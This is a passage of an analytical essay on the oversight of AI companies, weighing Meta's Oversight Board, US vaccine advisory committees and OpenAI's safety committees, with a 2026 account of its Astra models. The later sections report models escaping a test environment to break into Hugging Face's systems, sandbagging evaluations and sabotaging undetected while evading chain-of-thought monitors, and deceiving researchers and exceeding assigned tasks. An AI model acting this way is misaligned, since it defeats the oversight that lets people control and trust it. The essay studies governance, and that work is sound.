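The Board's binding power covers what happens to particular content. In October 2026, the Board criticised Meta for removing posts linked to an election in Brazil and to "No Kings", a protest movement against President Trump. Meta blamed technical glitches, according to *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (Combs, 2026). The Board can order Meta to restore such posts. But if faulty software removed them, Meta would have to repair the software to prevent more removals, and the Board can only advise on that.

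The same limit applies to deepfakes, realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI. In September 2026 the Board called Meta's rules for them inadequate (Bell, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'*) and asked Meta to prioritize AI content that users report. The Board's remit has grown a little, and in 2025 the Board began its first review of how Meta disables whole accounts, but the remit can grow only if Meta agrees.

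The Board's money also comes from Meta. The founding member writes in Just Security that this has not compromised the Board's independence, and its harsh recent criticism supports that. Dependence could still affect how the Board uses its time. For instance, it might be reluctant to use up its members' goodwill on a fight over something Meta will never give up. That would be almost impossible to see from outside. The founding member suggests a fund that the whole industry pays into, so that at least no single company could cut off funding for the body that oversees it.

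### The proposal to copy the Board for AI

In 2026 several members of the Oversight Board urged AI companies to set up something similar. Yoshino and Lemos made the case in July, and Suzanne Nossel, another member, followed in September with *Tying Tech to the Mast* (2026). In October the Board itself published an open letter to companies building AI, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026).

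Yoshino and Lemos want an AI company's overseers to be independent, come from many parts of the world, apply standards that the company can't change at its convenience, and publish their decisions. They also list minimum conditions, and the Oversight Board meets most of them, at least formally.

| Condition for an AI oversight body | Position at the Oversight Board |
|---|---|
| Funding the company cannot take back | Meta cannot reclaim past grants, but future money depends on it |
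| Fixed, staggered terms, with removal only for cause | Fixed terms, and removal only for breaking the code of conduct |
| Members from around the world | 21 members from all continents, though representation is uneven |
| Published decisions with reasons | Yes |
| A defined remit that can adapt, and a duty to act | Mainly posts, with a first review of account bans |
| Clear separation of binding decisions from advice, with a public response to both | Yes |

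A ruling on one post is very different from a ruling on the release of an AI model. Yoshino and Lemos concede that content moderation differs from AI governance, but they argue that both face the problem of how to constrain private companies with immense power over the public, and that much of the Board's structure would carry over. This is a good argument for having some outside body whose members and funding are secure, but a much weaker one that AI companies would obey it as reliably as Meta obeys the Board.

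Putting a post back costs Meta almost nothing, whereas a developer that holds back a frontier model for three months could lose a great deal of revenue and its lead over competitors. Meta's compliance with two hundred low-stakes rulings is therefore weak evidence that a developer would obey a ruling to delay a release. Meta also accepted only advice, not binding rulings, on its general content rules, where a change can affect its whole business. A decision to release a model is more like a change to those rules than a decision about a single post.

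The evidence is different too. Board members can look at the post they are judging and read the rule it supposedly broke, while a panel reviewing a model has to rely largely on the company's tests, and the model may behave differently once millions of people use it. None of the minimum conditions in the table gives the panel a right to run its own tests or see the raw results, which seems a serious omission for a body that would rule on releases.

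The Board also usually steps in after Meta has acted, and a wrongly removed post can be restored. The founding member writing in Just Security accepts that a body that only reviews individual cases after the harm is "structurally too slow for AI", and wants an AI body to have the mandate and resources to anticipate risks. The Board has done some of this in its policy opinions, such as the one on Community Notes, but those are advisory, and it has no record of binding a company before the company acts on something important.

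It is also unclear what standard the panel would apply. The Board relies on international human rights law, which Meta did not write and cannot amend. That law helps somewhat with privacy or free expression, but it sets no acceptable level of risk for helping someone build a biological weapon. A panel could use the company's own safety policy instead, and Yoshino and Lemos would allow this if the company had committed itself in advance. But according to Just Security, in February 2026 Anthropic removed from its safety policy a central promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. A panel that could enforce the policy but had no say over its text would have lost its main ground for stopping a release.

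The Board's experience fits other decisions at AI companies better. A user may complain that a chatbot wrongly refused to discuss a political subject, or that the company closed an account without a good reason. Like disputes over posts, these complaints are numerous, fairly easy to correct and easy for outsiders to examine. In July 2026 the Board tested ten AI models and reported that leading ones could be restricting their users' free expression, a concern close to its existing work.

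The Board's members are not neutral judges of whether AI companies need a body like theirs, because a second company would bring new money and make the Board less dependent on Meta. Engadget reported in *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* that no company other than Meta had publicly shown interest in working with the Board when it released its tests.

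## How advice is avoided without being rejected

Researchers can count an override only if a review panel gave advice and the decision-maker did not follow it. A decision-maker who expects unwelcome advice can avoid asking for it, ask a narrower question, keep evidence from the panel, act before the panel answers, or replace or close the panel. These moves often leave no override to count, and some raise the agreement rate. Each also has legitimate uses, so a rule against it needs exceptions.

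### Not asking

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) recommends which vaccines Americans should receive and when. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, publishes the official schedule, and for decades it changed the schedule only after ACIP had made a recommendation. On May 27, 2025, the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., ordered the CDC to stop recommending Covid-19 vaccines for pregnant women and healthy children, although nobody had consulted ACIP.

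On January 5, 2026, Jim O'Neill, then the CDC's director, cut the number of vaccines routinely recommended for children from 17 to 11, again without ACIP. A month earlier, President Trump had told the health department to "fast track" a comparison with other countries' schedules. O'Neill acted on recommendations from the heads of three other health agencies.

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups were already suing over the earlier changes, and they added this one to their case. In *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, Murphy (2026), a federal judge in Massachusetts, found that the January change was probably unlawful. He inferred a duty to consult ACIP from several laws that attach consequences to its recommendations. For example, private insurers must cover the vaccines it recommends at no charge, and a federal programme buys children's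 vaccines from a list that ACIP draws up. He reasoned that these references to ACIP would be pointless if the CDC could act without it. Even without such a duty, he added, the CDC could not drop a decades-old practice without explaining why.

The government argued that the secretary's general power to advise the states covered the change, and that courts could not review how he used it. When Murphy asked whether a court could review official advice to catch measles, the government's lawyer said it could not.

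The challenge to the May order was less successful. Murphy thought the order might be only an internal instruction, which courts do not review, and that if not, the CDC's later changes had probably superseded it. An agency that skips its advisers may therefore escape review because it has replaced its decision before a judge considers it.

Some questions do not need a panel, and a committee that had to approve every small correction to a schedule would have less time for hard decisions. Murphy accepted that some circumstances might justify bypassing ACIP, but he found no explanation in the record beyond the president's instruction. A rule to prevent unexplained bypasses would list in advance the decisions that need advice and require published reasons for any exception. The FDA already follows a similar rule for drugs with new active ingredients. At an AI company, the list would have to include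 internal use and limited trials. Otherwise, staff could give a model to thousands of people without seeking advice by calling the release a test.

### Asking a narrower question

When the FDA reviewed aducanumab, it asked its advisory committee only about the evidence from one trial, then approved the drug on a different ground, its effect on plaques in the brain. The committee had voted no by such a wide margin that people still called the approval an override. If it had voted yes, nobody could have told from the vote what it thought about the broader question of whether to approve the drug.

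Suppose an AI company asks its safety panel only whether a new model gives more help with biological weapons than the last one. The panel finds that it does not. The company then releases the model and announces that the panel found no added risk. The release would count as agreement with the panel even if several members think the model is dangerously good at breaking into computer networks, because nobody asked them about that.

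Narrow questions are often better because they keep experts to what they know and leave the weighing of risks and benefits to whoever is responsible for it. The ozone panel weakened its advice by mixing that weighing with its expert findings. A rule against using narrow questions to avoid advice should therefore still allow them, but let the panel add questions of its own and stop the decision-maker from relying on a ground the panel never considered. Under such a rule, the FDA would have had to ask its panel whether removing plaques was reasonably likely to predict a benefit. It had about seven months between the vote and the approval to do so.

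### Withholding evidence

Andrew Mosholder, a reviewer at the FDA, analysed trials of antidepressants in children and concluded that the drugs raised the risk of suicidal behaviour. When the agency's advisers met in February 2004, his managers did not let him present that conclusion. The managers thought the drug companies had classified the events in the trials too inconsistently to support it, and they had asked specialists at Columbia University to reclassify them. The new analysis also indicated a higher risk. The advisers considered it in September and recommended the agency's strongest type of warning, which the FDA ordered in October.

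The managers had a reason to wait, since a false alarm could have put families off a treatment that some children needed. But scientific committees exist largely to judge how much weight to give uncertain data. The FDA could have shown the advisers Mosholder's analysis together with his managers' doubts about it.

A decision-maker can also restrict what a panel learns by removing the people who bring it evidence. ACIP's workgroups study the research and draft the recommendations on which the full committee votes. In the summer of 2025, Kennedy called outside medical organisations special interests and barred them from the workgroups. These organisations do have interests of their own, but their representatives helped review the evidence and had no vote on the committee. Disclosing those interests would have dealt with much of the problem without losing the representatives' knowledge.

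The panel should get everything the decision-maker's staff have on the question, but this is hard to enforce because a panel cannot ask for a test result it has never heard of. *How to design an AI ethics board* suggests two partial remedies. The board could commission its own outside audit or hire people to look for weaknesses by attacking the model. It could also serve as a contact point for whistleblowers, such as an engineer whose manager wants to release a model despite a severe safety flaw the engineer has found. Employees would need to know about this role and trust the board to protect them.

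### Deciding before the advice arrives

Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, had an ethics board to advise it on AI and policing technology. In June 2022, nine days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, the company announced that it planned to develop Taser-armed drones for use in schools. It had not consulted the board about this plan, but weeks earlier a majority of the board had advised against even a small trial of Taser drones with police. A researcher could reasonably count the case either as an override of that advice or as a failure to seek advice on the more ambitious plan.

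Urgency, the usual defence for acting first, was a weak one here because the drones did not exist yet and announcing them a week later would not have left any school less safe. The announcement also made the board's advice harder to follow, since Axon could now change course only by reversing its decision publicly.

In a real emergency the decision-maker has to act first. If a model is leaking customers' private data, the company should switch it off without waiting for a panel of seven experts to meet. A rule could allow emergency action but make it lapse unless the panel reviews it within, say, two weeks. In all other cases, the company would not announce a plan or commit money to it until the panel had answered or missed a deadline. Drukarch and Viktorova recommend something similar in *Embedding Ethical Oversight in AI Governance through Independent Review*. They want review to begin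 when a project is still an idea, and its outcome to be tied to approvals, budgets and timelines.

### Resignation as a sanction

Nine of the eleven members of Axon's board resigned, and the company paused the project. The two announcements came within about a day of each other, after several days of public criticism, some of it from the board itself. Axon might therefore have paused the project even if every member had stayed.

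Resignation puts pressure on a decision-maker by making it public that advice was not followed. It should work best when many members leave together over a plan that the decision-maker can still drop easily, as happened at Axon, which had little more than an announcement to withdraw. The three FDA advisers who resigned over aducanumab left after the agency had approved the drug, and the agency did not reverse its decision. Two cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered.

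The members who resigned from Axon's board may have helped to stop one product, but they gave up their say over all the later ones. *How to design an AI ethics board* describes the board as effectively discontinued after the walkout. Later in 2022 the company announced a new council, focused on ethics and racial equity, to comment on only some of its products.

Members who resign are usually the ones who disagreed. Suppose a board of eleven opposes a plan by nine votes to two, and the nine leave. If the company doesn't replace them, the board will support the next such plan by two votes to none. Resignation may therefore be more useful as a threat than as an act, although the threat did not stop Axon from making its announcement. A right to publish a dissent would let members expose a bad decision and stay to argue about the next one.

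### Replacing the members

On June 9, 2025, Kennedy dismissed all 17 members of ACIP. He announced the first replacements two days later and appointed more in September and January. The medical groups challenged three of the new committee's votes:

| Meeting in 2025 | What the new committee recommended |
|---|---|
| June | Flu vaccines without thimerosal, a preservative |
| September | Covid-19 vaccination as an individual decision between patient and doctor, no longer routine |
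| December | Hepatitis B vaccination, including the dose at birth, as an individual decision for babies whose mothers test negative (8–3) |

The CDC put all three of the new committee's recommendations into effect. This 100 percent agreement rate is a poor measure of the committee's influence, because Kennedy had chosen the members himself.

The laws that tie insurance coverage to ACIP's recommendations gave Kennedy a reason to want a different committee. Controlling who gives advice is much more valuable when the advice has legal effect, because a decision-maker can simply ignore advice that has none. Even so, the January cut to the childhood schedule bypassed the committee, which by then consisted of Kennedy's own appointees.

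The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires a committee's membership to be "fairly balanced" in its points of view and for the work it has to do. Murphy found that at most six of the fifteen members serving in March 2026 had meaningful experience with vaccines. Choosing members had historically taken about two years and included an open call for candidates, but Kennedy's first round took less than four months by the most generous estimate. On March 16, Murphy suspended thirteen of the appointments, every vote the new committee had taken and the January schedule, pending a full decision in the case.

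The government appealed only the block on the thirteen appointments. In its *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* (2026), the Department of Justice complained that one judge had "frozen the architecture of the national immunization system". Raymond (2026), in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*, reported on the October 6 hearing before the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston. The government argued that Kennedy could not rebuild the committee because the judge might block new appointees too. Chief Judge David Barron said the order did not explain why blocking the appointees was legally justified. ACIP had not met since the March ruling. It had cancelled two meetings and seemed likely to cancel a third in late October. On November 10, IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026)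 still described the policy questions as open.

The government's complaint is only partly convincing. Murphy had expressly declined to stop the health department from assembling a lawful committee, so Kennedy could have started again with people who knew about vaccines. But a proper search takes time, and because the court had blocked the unbalanced panel, the CDC meanwhile had no committee to advise it on that winter's flu shots.

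The president did not wait for one. In August he signed an executive order that recommended fewer vaccines for most children and urged parents and doctors to space them out, according to Law360's *Trump Revives Push To Reduce Kids' Vaccine Schedule*. Murphy had already held that an agency cannot skip the required procedure because the president told it to, but that reasoning may not apply to advice the president gives directly to parents. In September a federal judge in California let a group of states pursue a separate challenge to the cuts in childhood vaccine recommendations, according to Law360's *State Coalition Can Pursue Challenge To HHS Vax Overhaul*.

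There is a good democratic argument for letting a new government change its advisers. Its voters expect it to listen to different people, and a committee chosen entirely by its opponents could frustrate it for years. Murphy's ruling allows such changes. He did not order Kennedy to take back the 17 former members, and he agreed that an agency can strike many different balances. He objected to the new members' qualifications and to how Kennedy had picked them. A government can bring in new points of view and still require its vaccine advisers to be experts on vaccines.

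Staggered terms with removal only for misconduct would slow the replacement of a committee's members but not prevent it. If 17 members served staggered four-year terms, a new secretary could fill about four seats a year and would have a majority after a little over two years. Written qualifications also help if the decision-maker cannot rewrite them. Murphy assessed the committee partly against ACIP's charter, which the health secretary signs. CIDRAP's *New ACIP charter could allow RFK Jr. to further restrict vaccine access* reports critics' fears about what a revised charter would permit.

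### Closing the body

In 2019 Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, an outside group that would advise it on developing AI responsibly. Employees and others objected to some of the members, especially the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Google shut the council down about a week after announcing it, before it had given any advice.

Drukarch and Viktorova conclude that a company needs to be open about how it selects members and must give the body clear authority. The first point fits the facts, but the second is doubtful, because the protest was about who would sit on the council, and giving those people more power would probably have made it louder. The case shows how easily a company can end a body that exists only by its own decision. It does not show a company silencing its critics, since Google had no unwelcome advice to escape.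 Google could reasonably argue that a council with so little trust could not have done its job, but closing it left nobody in its place.

A charter or contract could guarantee a body's existence and funding for a fixed period, as Meta's trust partly does for the Oversight Board. If the body were dissolved, the charter or contract could also bar the company from making the decisions reserved for it until a successor is in place. The company would then have a reason to reform an unpopular body quickly.

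A rule against abolishing an advisory body does not help if the body never meets. The National Vaccine Advisory Committee, which is separate from ACIP, last met in 2024, before Kennedy took office, according to Roll Call's *Kennedy looks for new members for revamped vaccine committee* (2026). The committee stopped giving advice without being abolished. Requiring a minimum number of meetings each year would help, especially if members could call one themselves.

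## OpenAI's safety committees, from recommendation to power to halt

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of leaders from across the company, advises the chief executive on whether a model's safeguards are good enough. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can overrule the company and halt a release. It is a board committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company.

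### How a release decision reaches the chief executive

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), last updated on April 15 of that year, sets out the rules for the SAG. It covers severe harm, meaning that thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or that the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tests for three kinds of dangerous capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each has two thresholds. A model at the High threshold could make an existing danger much worse, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon, and it needs safeguards before release. A model at the Critical threshold could create a new kind of danger, and it also needs safeguards during development.

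Suppose a model may have reached the High threshold in biology. Staff run automated tests and send the SAG a Capabilities Report. The SAG can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for deeper study, such as laboratory trials or tests by outsiders. If it has, the SAG also gets a Safeguards Report, which covers how the harm could happen, the protection against each route, how well the protections work and how much risk remains. The SAG can then recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards too weak and propose conditions, such as limiting the model to vetted laboratories.

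Appendix B of the framework leaves "all final decisions" to OpenAI's leadership, which it defines as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. The framework sets no standard that leadership must meet to override advice. In the example, the chief executive could read the advice to limit the model to vetted laboratories, accept the remaining risk and release the model to everyone. The SSC can review that decision and demand reports, and the board can reverse it or order a different course.

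The SAG makes a few decisions itself. It approves the company's accounts of how each capability could lead to severe harm, and it has the final say when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. The second power matters because a model outside the framework needs neither report.

### Terms that keep the SAG advisory

OpenAI's leadership appoints the SAG's members for one-year terms and chooses whether to reappoint them. A member who wants a second term therefore has a reason to avoid advice that leadership would dislike. Leadership also appoints the chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. As written, this rule would allow the chair of a seven-member SAG to recommend release on the group's behalf even if the other six members were opposed.

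Under the framework, the SAG should also keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This is a reasonable way to avoid needless delay, but it means the SAG weighs disruption to the business before leadership sees its advice. Even if leadership almost always agreed with the SAG, that would therefore show little about the SAG's influence.

Leadership can also decide without the SAG. Under Appendix B, the SAG cannot "filibuster". If the chief executive had to wait for the SAG's advice, the group could block any release by never finishing its report. A company may also need to act within hours when a model turns out to be dangerous. However, the clause that lets leadership act alone is not limited to emergencies, and the framework already has a fast track for urgent risks. A narrower clause would let leadership restrict a model without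 the SAG but require the SAG's advice before a release.

Employees could find out when the SAG is overridden. OpenAI documents the SAG's reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary of its recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. They can also report violations of the framework, although an override is not a violation. For major releases, OpenAI promises to explain its decision publicly but does not promise to publish the SAG's recommendation, so outsiders might never learn that the two differed.

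OpenAI published the first version of the framework in December 2023. According to the list of changes in the 2025 version, the company used to check safeguards by running its capability tests again on the protected model. It now calls that approach flawed and assesses each safeguard separately. This is probably better science, since a skilled attacker may still get answers from a model that refuses a standard set of questions. But deciding whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk takes judgement, while anyone can compare a test score with a limit. The change makes it easier for a chief executive to disagree with the SAG, because there may be no score to explain away. The only governance change listed is a clarification of the process, in which the SAG makes recommendations to leadership.

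The 2025 version also lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened, find that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the competitor. These conditions would discourage OpenAI from lowering its safeguards casually, but the company itself judges whether it has met them.

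### How the SSC gained its veto

The SSC also began as an advisory body. OpenAI (2024) announced it on May 28 of that year, six months after an earlier board had dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Altman was one of its nine original members, along with three other directors and five senior staff, so six of the nine worked for the company they were reviewing. The committee was to make recommendations to the full board, and its first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI promised to publish the recommendations it adopted, which would not reveal any it had rejected.

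After the review, the SSC became an independent committee of the board, according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). Altman and the staff were no longer listed as members. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora, Paul Nakasone, a retired general, and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Company leaders would brief the committee on the safety tests for major releases. The committee would, "along with the full board", have the authority to delay a release until OpenAI dealt with the safety concerns. The wording leaves it unclear whether the committee could delay a release if the rest of the board disagreed.

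The SSC gained a firmer power in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained commitments from OpenAI in return for not opposing the plan, which the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists. Under these commitments, the SSC stays with the nonprofit and can require safety measures, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". It can do so even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release, so OpenAI cannot remove the SSC's grounds for objecting by rewriting those thresholds.

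The SSC has a one-way veto over releases. The commitment does not mention halting a model's training or its use inside the company. The power to require "mitigation measures" might cover both, and the committee also oversees development, but its clearest power applies only when OpenAI is about to let outsiders use a model.

It is also unclear what happens if the SSC says nothing. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a group that had campaigned against the company's original plan, describes the nonprofit as having "approval rights" over safety decisions. That would mean a release has to wait until the committee approves it. But the commitment refers to halting, and Appendix B gives the SSC "visibility" and a right of review without requiring anyone to wait for its answer. A document from September 2024 apparently defines the committee's powers more fully,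 but it isn't public.

OpenAI's documents also differ on how much say the SSC has over the company's safety rules. In September 2024, OpenAI planned an integrated safety framework for model launches that the SSC would approve. Under the 2025 Preparedness Framework, the SAG reviews proposed changes and leadership decides. Under the later *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers how OpenAI meets Californian and European rules, staff present material updates to the SSC "for oversight". This is a much weaker role than approval, but the documents concern different frameworks, so the committee has not necessarily lost a power.

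The later document refers readers to Appendix B for details of how OpenAI decides on releases. The appendix does little to constrain the chief executive, because it permits releases against the advice of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG).

### Who could enforce the commitments

The attorneys general have the clearest route to court. In Delaware, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit, in OpenAI's case all of humanity. On Not For Private Gain's reading, the attorneys general could act if OpenAI broke the agreements or if the SSC allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. The company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not its shareholders' interests, when deciding on safety and security.

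The foundation can remove the company's directors if they defy the SSC. But when the restructuring took effect, the two boards had the same members except for Kolter, who sat only on the foundation's. As chair of the SSC, he may not sit on the company's board, though he can attend its meetings and receives the information its directors get. OpenAI agreed to have at least two directors who serve only on the foundation's board within a year. Directors who serve on both boards may still have to judge a plan for the foundation after supporting it at the company. The attorneys general require them to attend annual training on their separate duties, but this will not remove the conflict.

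Timing makes enforcement harder. OpenAI's senior executives must be available to meet the staff of the attorneys general at least quarterly. The company must also give 21 days' notice of transactions that would narrow the nonprofit's rights, but this requirement does not cover model releases. In 2026 OpenAI released a model 27 days after suspecting that it had reached the Critical threshold, so both events could have fallen between two quarterly meetings. A lawsuit would probably begin after the release. The attorneys general could still seek changes to a model that runs on OpenAI's servers, because the company can restrict it or switch it off there.

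The foundation also has a financial reason not to delay a release. It owned about 26 percent of the company after the restructuring, a stake worth roughly $130 billion. If a delay cut the company's value by 1 percent, the foundation would lose about $1.3 billion on paper. It will receive more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, and Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this rewards speed. The problem may be smaller than it sounds, because the money would go to a charity and not to the SSC's members. Still, directors with large spending plans may find it hard to ignore where the funds come from.

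### The August slowdown of Astra

OpenAI's decisions about its Astra models in 2026 tested this structure. In July the company disclosed that models in internal testing had escaped from a closed environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The SSC's power to halt a release would apply only at a later stage.

On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its Astra model. A model meets that threshold if, for example, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, added monitoring and planned tests with government agencies. According to Axios'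 *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, this may have been the first public case of a leading company slowing a model because of its ability to attack computers.

For a Critical model, the framework requires more than a partial pause. OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI continued some of the work under tighter controls. This complied with the rule if those controls met a Critical standard, or if the rule applies only once the company is sure that a model has crossed the threshold. The August 7 announcement does not settle either point. The SAG exists to advise on such questions, but the announcement attributes every finding and decision to "we" and mentions no committee.

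OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, it was still rewriting the document later in August, after finding that Astra might already have reached that level. The announcements of September 1 and 3 applied the framework without mentioning a new version, and the first used the same definition of Critical as the April 2025 text. OpenAI therefore appears to have judged its first Critical model under rules it had expected to replace by then.

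### The release on September 3

On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached the Critical threshold. The company believed that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", which is almost exactly the finding that the SAG is meant to make under the framework. The SAG may well have made it, but the announcement again attributes it only to "we".

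The announcement did include evidence. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Another test, based on the Hugging Face incident, gave the models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the systems around them. The earlier model, without its usual safeguards, tried to cheat this way in 56 percent of runs, while Astra did so in none.

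OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later. A limited set of organisations got it first, and paying customers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. OpenAI restricted the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reported that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its chain of thought, the text a model writes while working through a problem. OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading that text. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being detected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. A careful adviser could have argued for release because Astra broke fewer rules in ordinary tests, or for delay because good results mean less when a model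 can hide its reasoning. OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone on the SAG or the SSC argued for delay.

Сизов (2026) wrote in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, that the SSC has the final say on whether OpenAI releases models such as Astra. This fairly describes the committee's formal authority, but it doesn't establish that the committee voted on this release. Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent safety incidents.

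OpenAI introduced a check on internal use of its models that is closer to a binding verdict and doesn't depend on a committee. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes "blocking" alignment evaluations, which a model must pass before staff can use it, followed by an initial period of restricted use. People can't sway a test through flattery or persistence as they might an adviser, but how binding the test is depends on who sets the passing score and who can waive it.

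### The stops in late September

The Guardian reported on September 27 that OpenAI had halted training of its latest models, about a month after restarting a large training run that it had paused over the summer. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) links to the report and refers to the company's recent decisions to pause development, but does not identify who ordered the halt.

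On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). The company had planned to launch it in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), citing a Wall Street Journal story, reported that in internal tests the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted outside its assigned tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, publicly explained the decision.

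| Decision in 2026 | Reason given | Who explained it |
|---|---|---|
| August 7: some work on Astra paused | Company could not rule out Critical capability | OpenAI, in an unsigned post |
| September 3: GPT-6 Astra released | Safeguards judged sufficient | OpenAI, with executives briefing reporters |
| Late September: training halted | Safety concerns | Not identified |
| September 28: GPT-6.1 Astra withheld | Poor results on alignment tests | Head of safety systems |

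The public record does not show what the SAG recommended in any of the four decisions, who made the decision, or whether they disagreed. If OpenAI followed the usual steps in Appendix B, the SAG advised on the release and Altman or a delegate approved it. This is an assumption, because leadership may act without the SAG.

GPT-6.1 Astra seems to be the kind of case the SSC's wider power is meant for. The reported problems were deception and overreach, with no mention of the model crossing a new capability threshold. The SSC could have halted the model even without such a crossing, but management could equally have withdrawn it first. An announcement that the model missed "the bar" is consistent with either.

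### Paul Christiano joins the SSC

Between the release of GPT-6 Astra and the withholding of its successor, the SSC gained a member, Paul Christiano, who thinks the industry is taking too much risk. OpenAI announced on September 9 that he was joining the foundation's board, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026). While working at OpenAI, Christiano helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training language models on people's judgements. He left in 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, which studies whether AI models could threaten the people who make them.

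In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put his subjective estimate of the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 percent within a year and 15 percent within three years. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He joined the board because he thought OpenAI could reduce the danger significantly, and wrote that doing so was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of its practices.

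A committee with a veto still needs to understand what the company shows it, and of the four members OpenAI named in 2024, only Kolter was a machine learning researcher. Christiano's appointment addresses this weakness, since he should be able to notice a missing test or a weak argument. If he serves only on the foundation's board, he would also help OpenAI meet its commitment to have two such directors by late October 2026.

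The appointment is weaker evidence that the SSC will say no. A company under criticism gains credibility from appointing a well-known critic whether or not it follows his advice. Christiano joined six days after the riskiest release so far, so he had no vote on it. He was a member when OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, but nothing public connects him to that decision. He has asked the public to judge AI companies by "externally verifiable behavior and results". By that standard, his presence on the committee should count for little until it has visible effects.

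### Did oversight cause the stops?

The best evidence that OpenAI's oversight worked is that the company gave up things it wanted. It withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra a day before its annual developer event, and Jackson notes that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. In August, OpenAI announced its finding about Astra the day after reaching it. It used a threshold it had written before knowing which model would cross it or how much the delay would hurt the company. A veto can also work without being used, because managers who expect the SSC to halt a model may withdraw it themselves. Meta similarly reverses some decisions once its Oversight Board picks a case.

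The argument that managers simply chose to stop rests mostly on timing. All the stops followed the Hugging Face break-in, and OpenAI says it paused some training for two weeks after the incident to secure the systems used for that training. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the incident had begun a broader change in how AI companies thought about safety. By September the whole industry was also under pressure to slow down, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). After that much bad publicity, releasing a model known to deceive its testers could have harmed OpenAI more than holding it back. However, OpenAI said in August that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the break-in.

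The two explanations fit different decisions. OpenAI says it paused training for two weeks in response to an incident. The August slowdown began with a test result and a written threshold, so the framework probably affected it, although the break-in may have led the company to apply the threshold more strictly. The withholding of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that safety tests can change a launch plan at OpenAI, but not that either committee could have overruled a chief executive who wanted to go ahead.

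Jackson thinks OpenAI deserves credit for holding the model back but finds it worrying that a private company makes such decisions at all. Competitors, or OpenAI itself next time, may not show the same restraint. The company plans to build later versions on the same base model, so it will soon have to decide again whether one is safe enough. Jackson also cites a report, published the same day by the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale, carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. Under the framework, OpenAI should review its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they are not working as expected, and the SSC could require changes.

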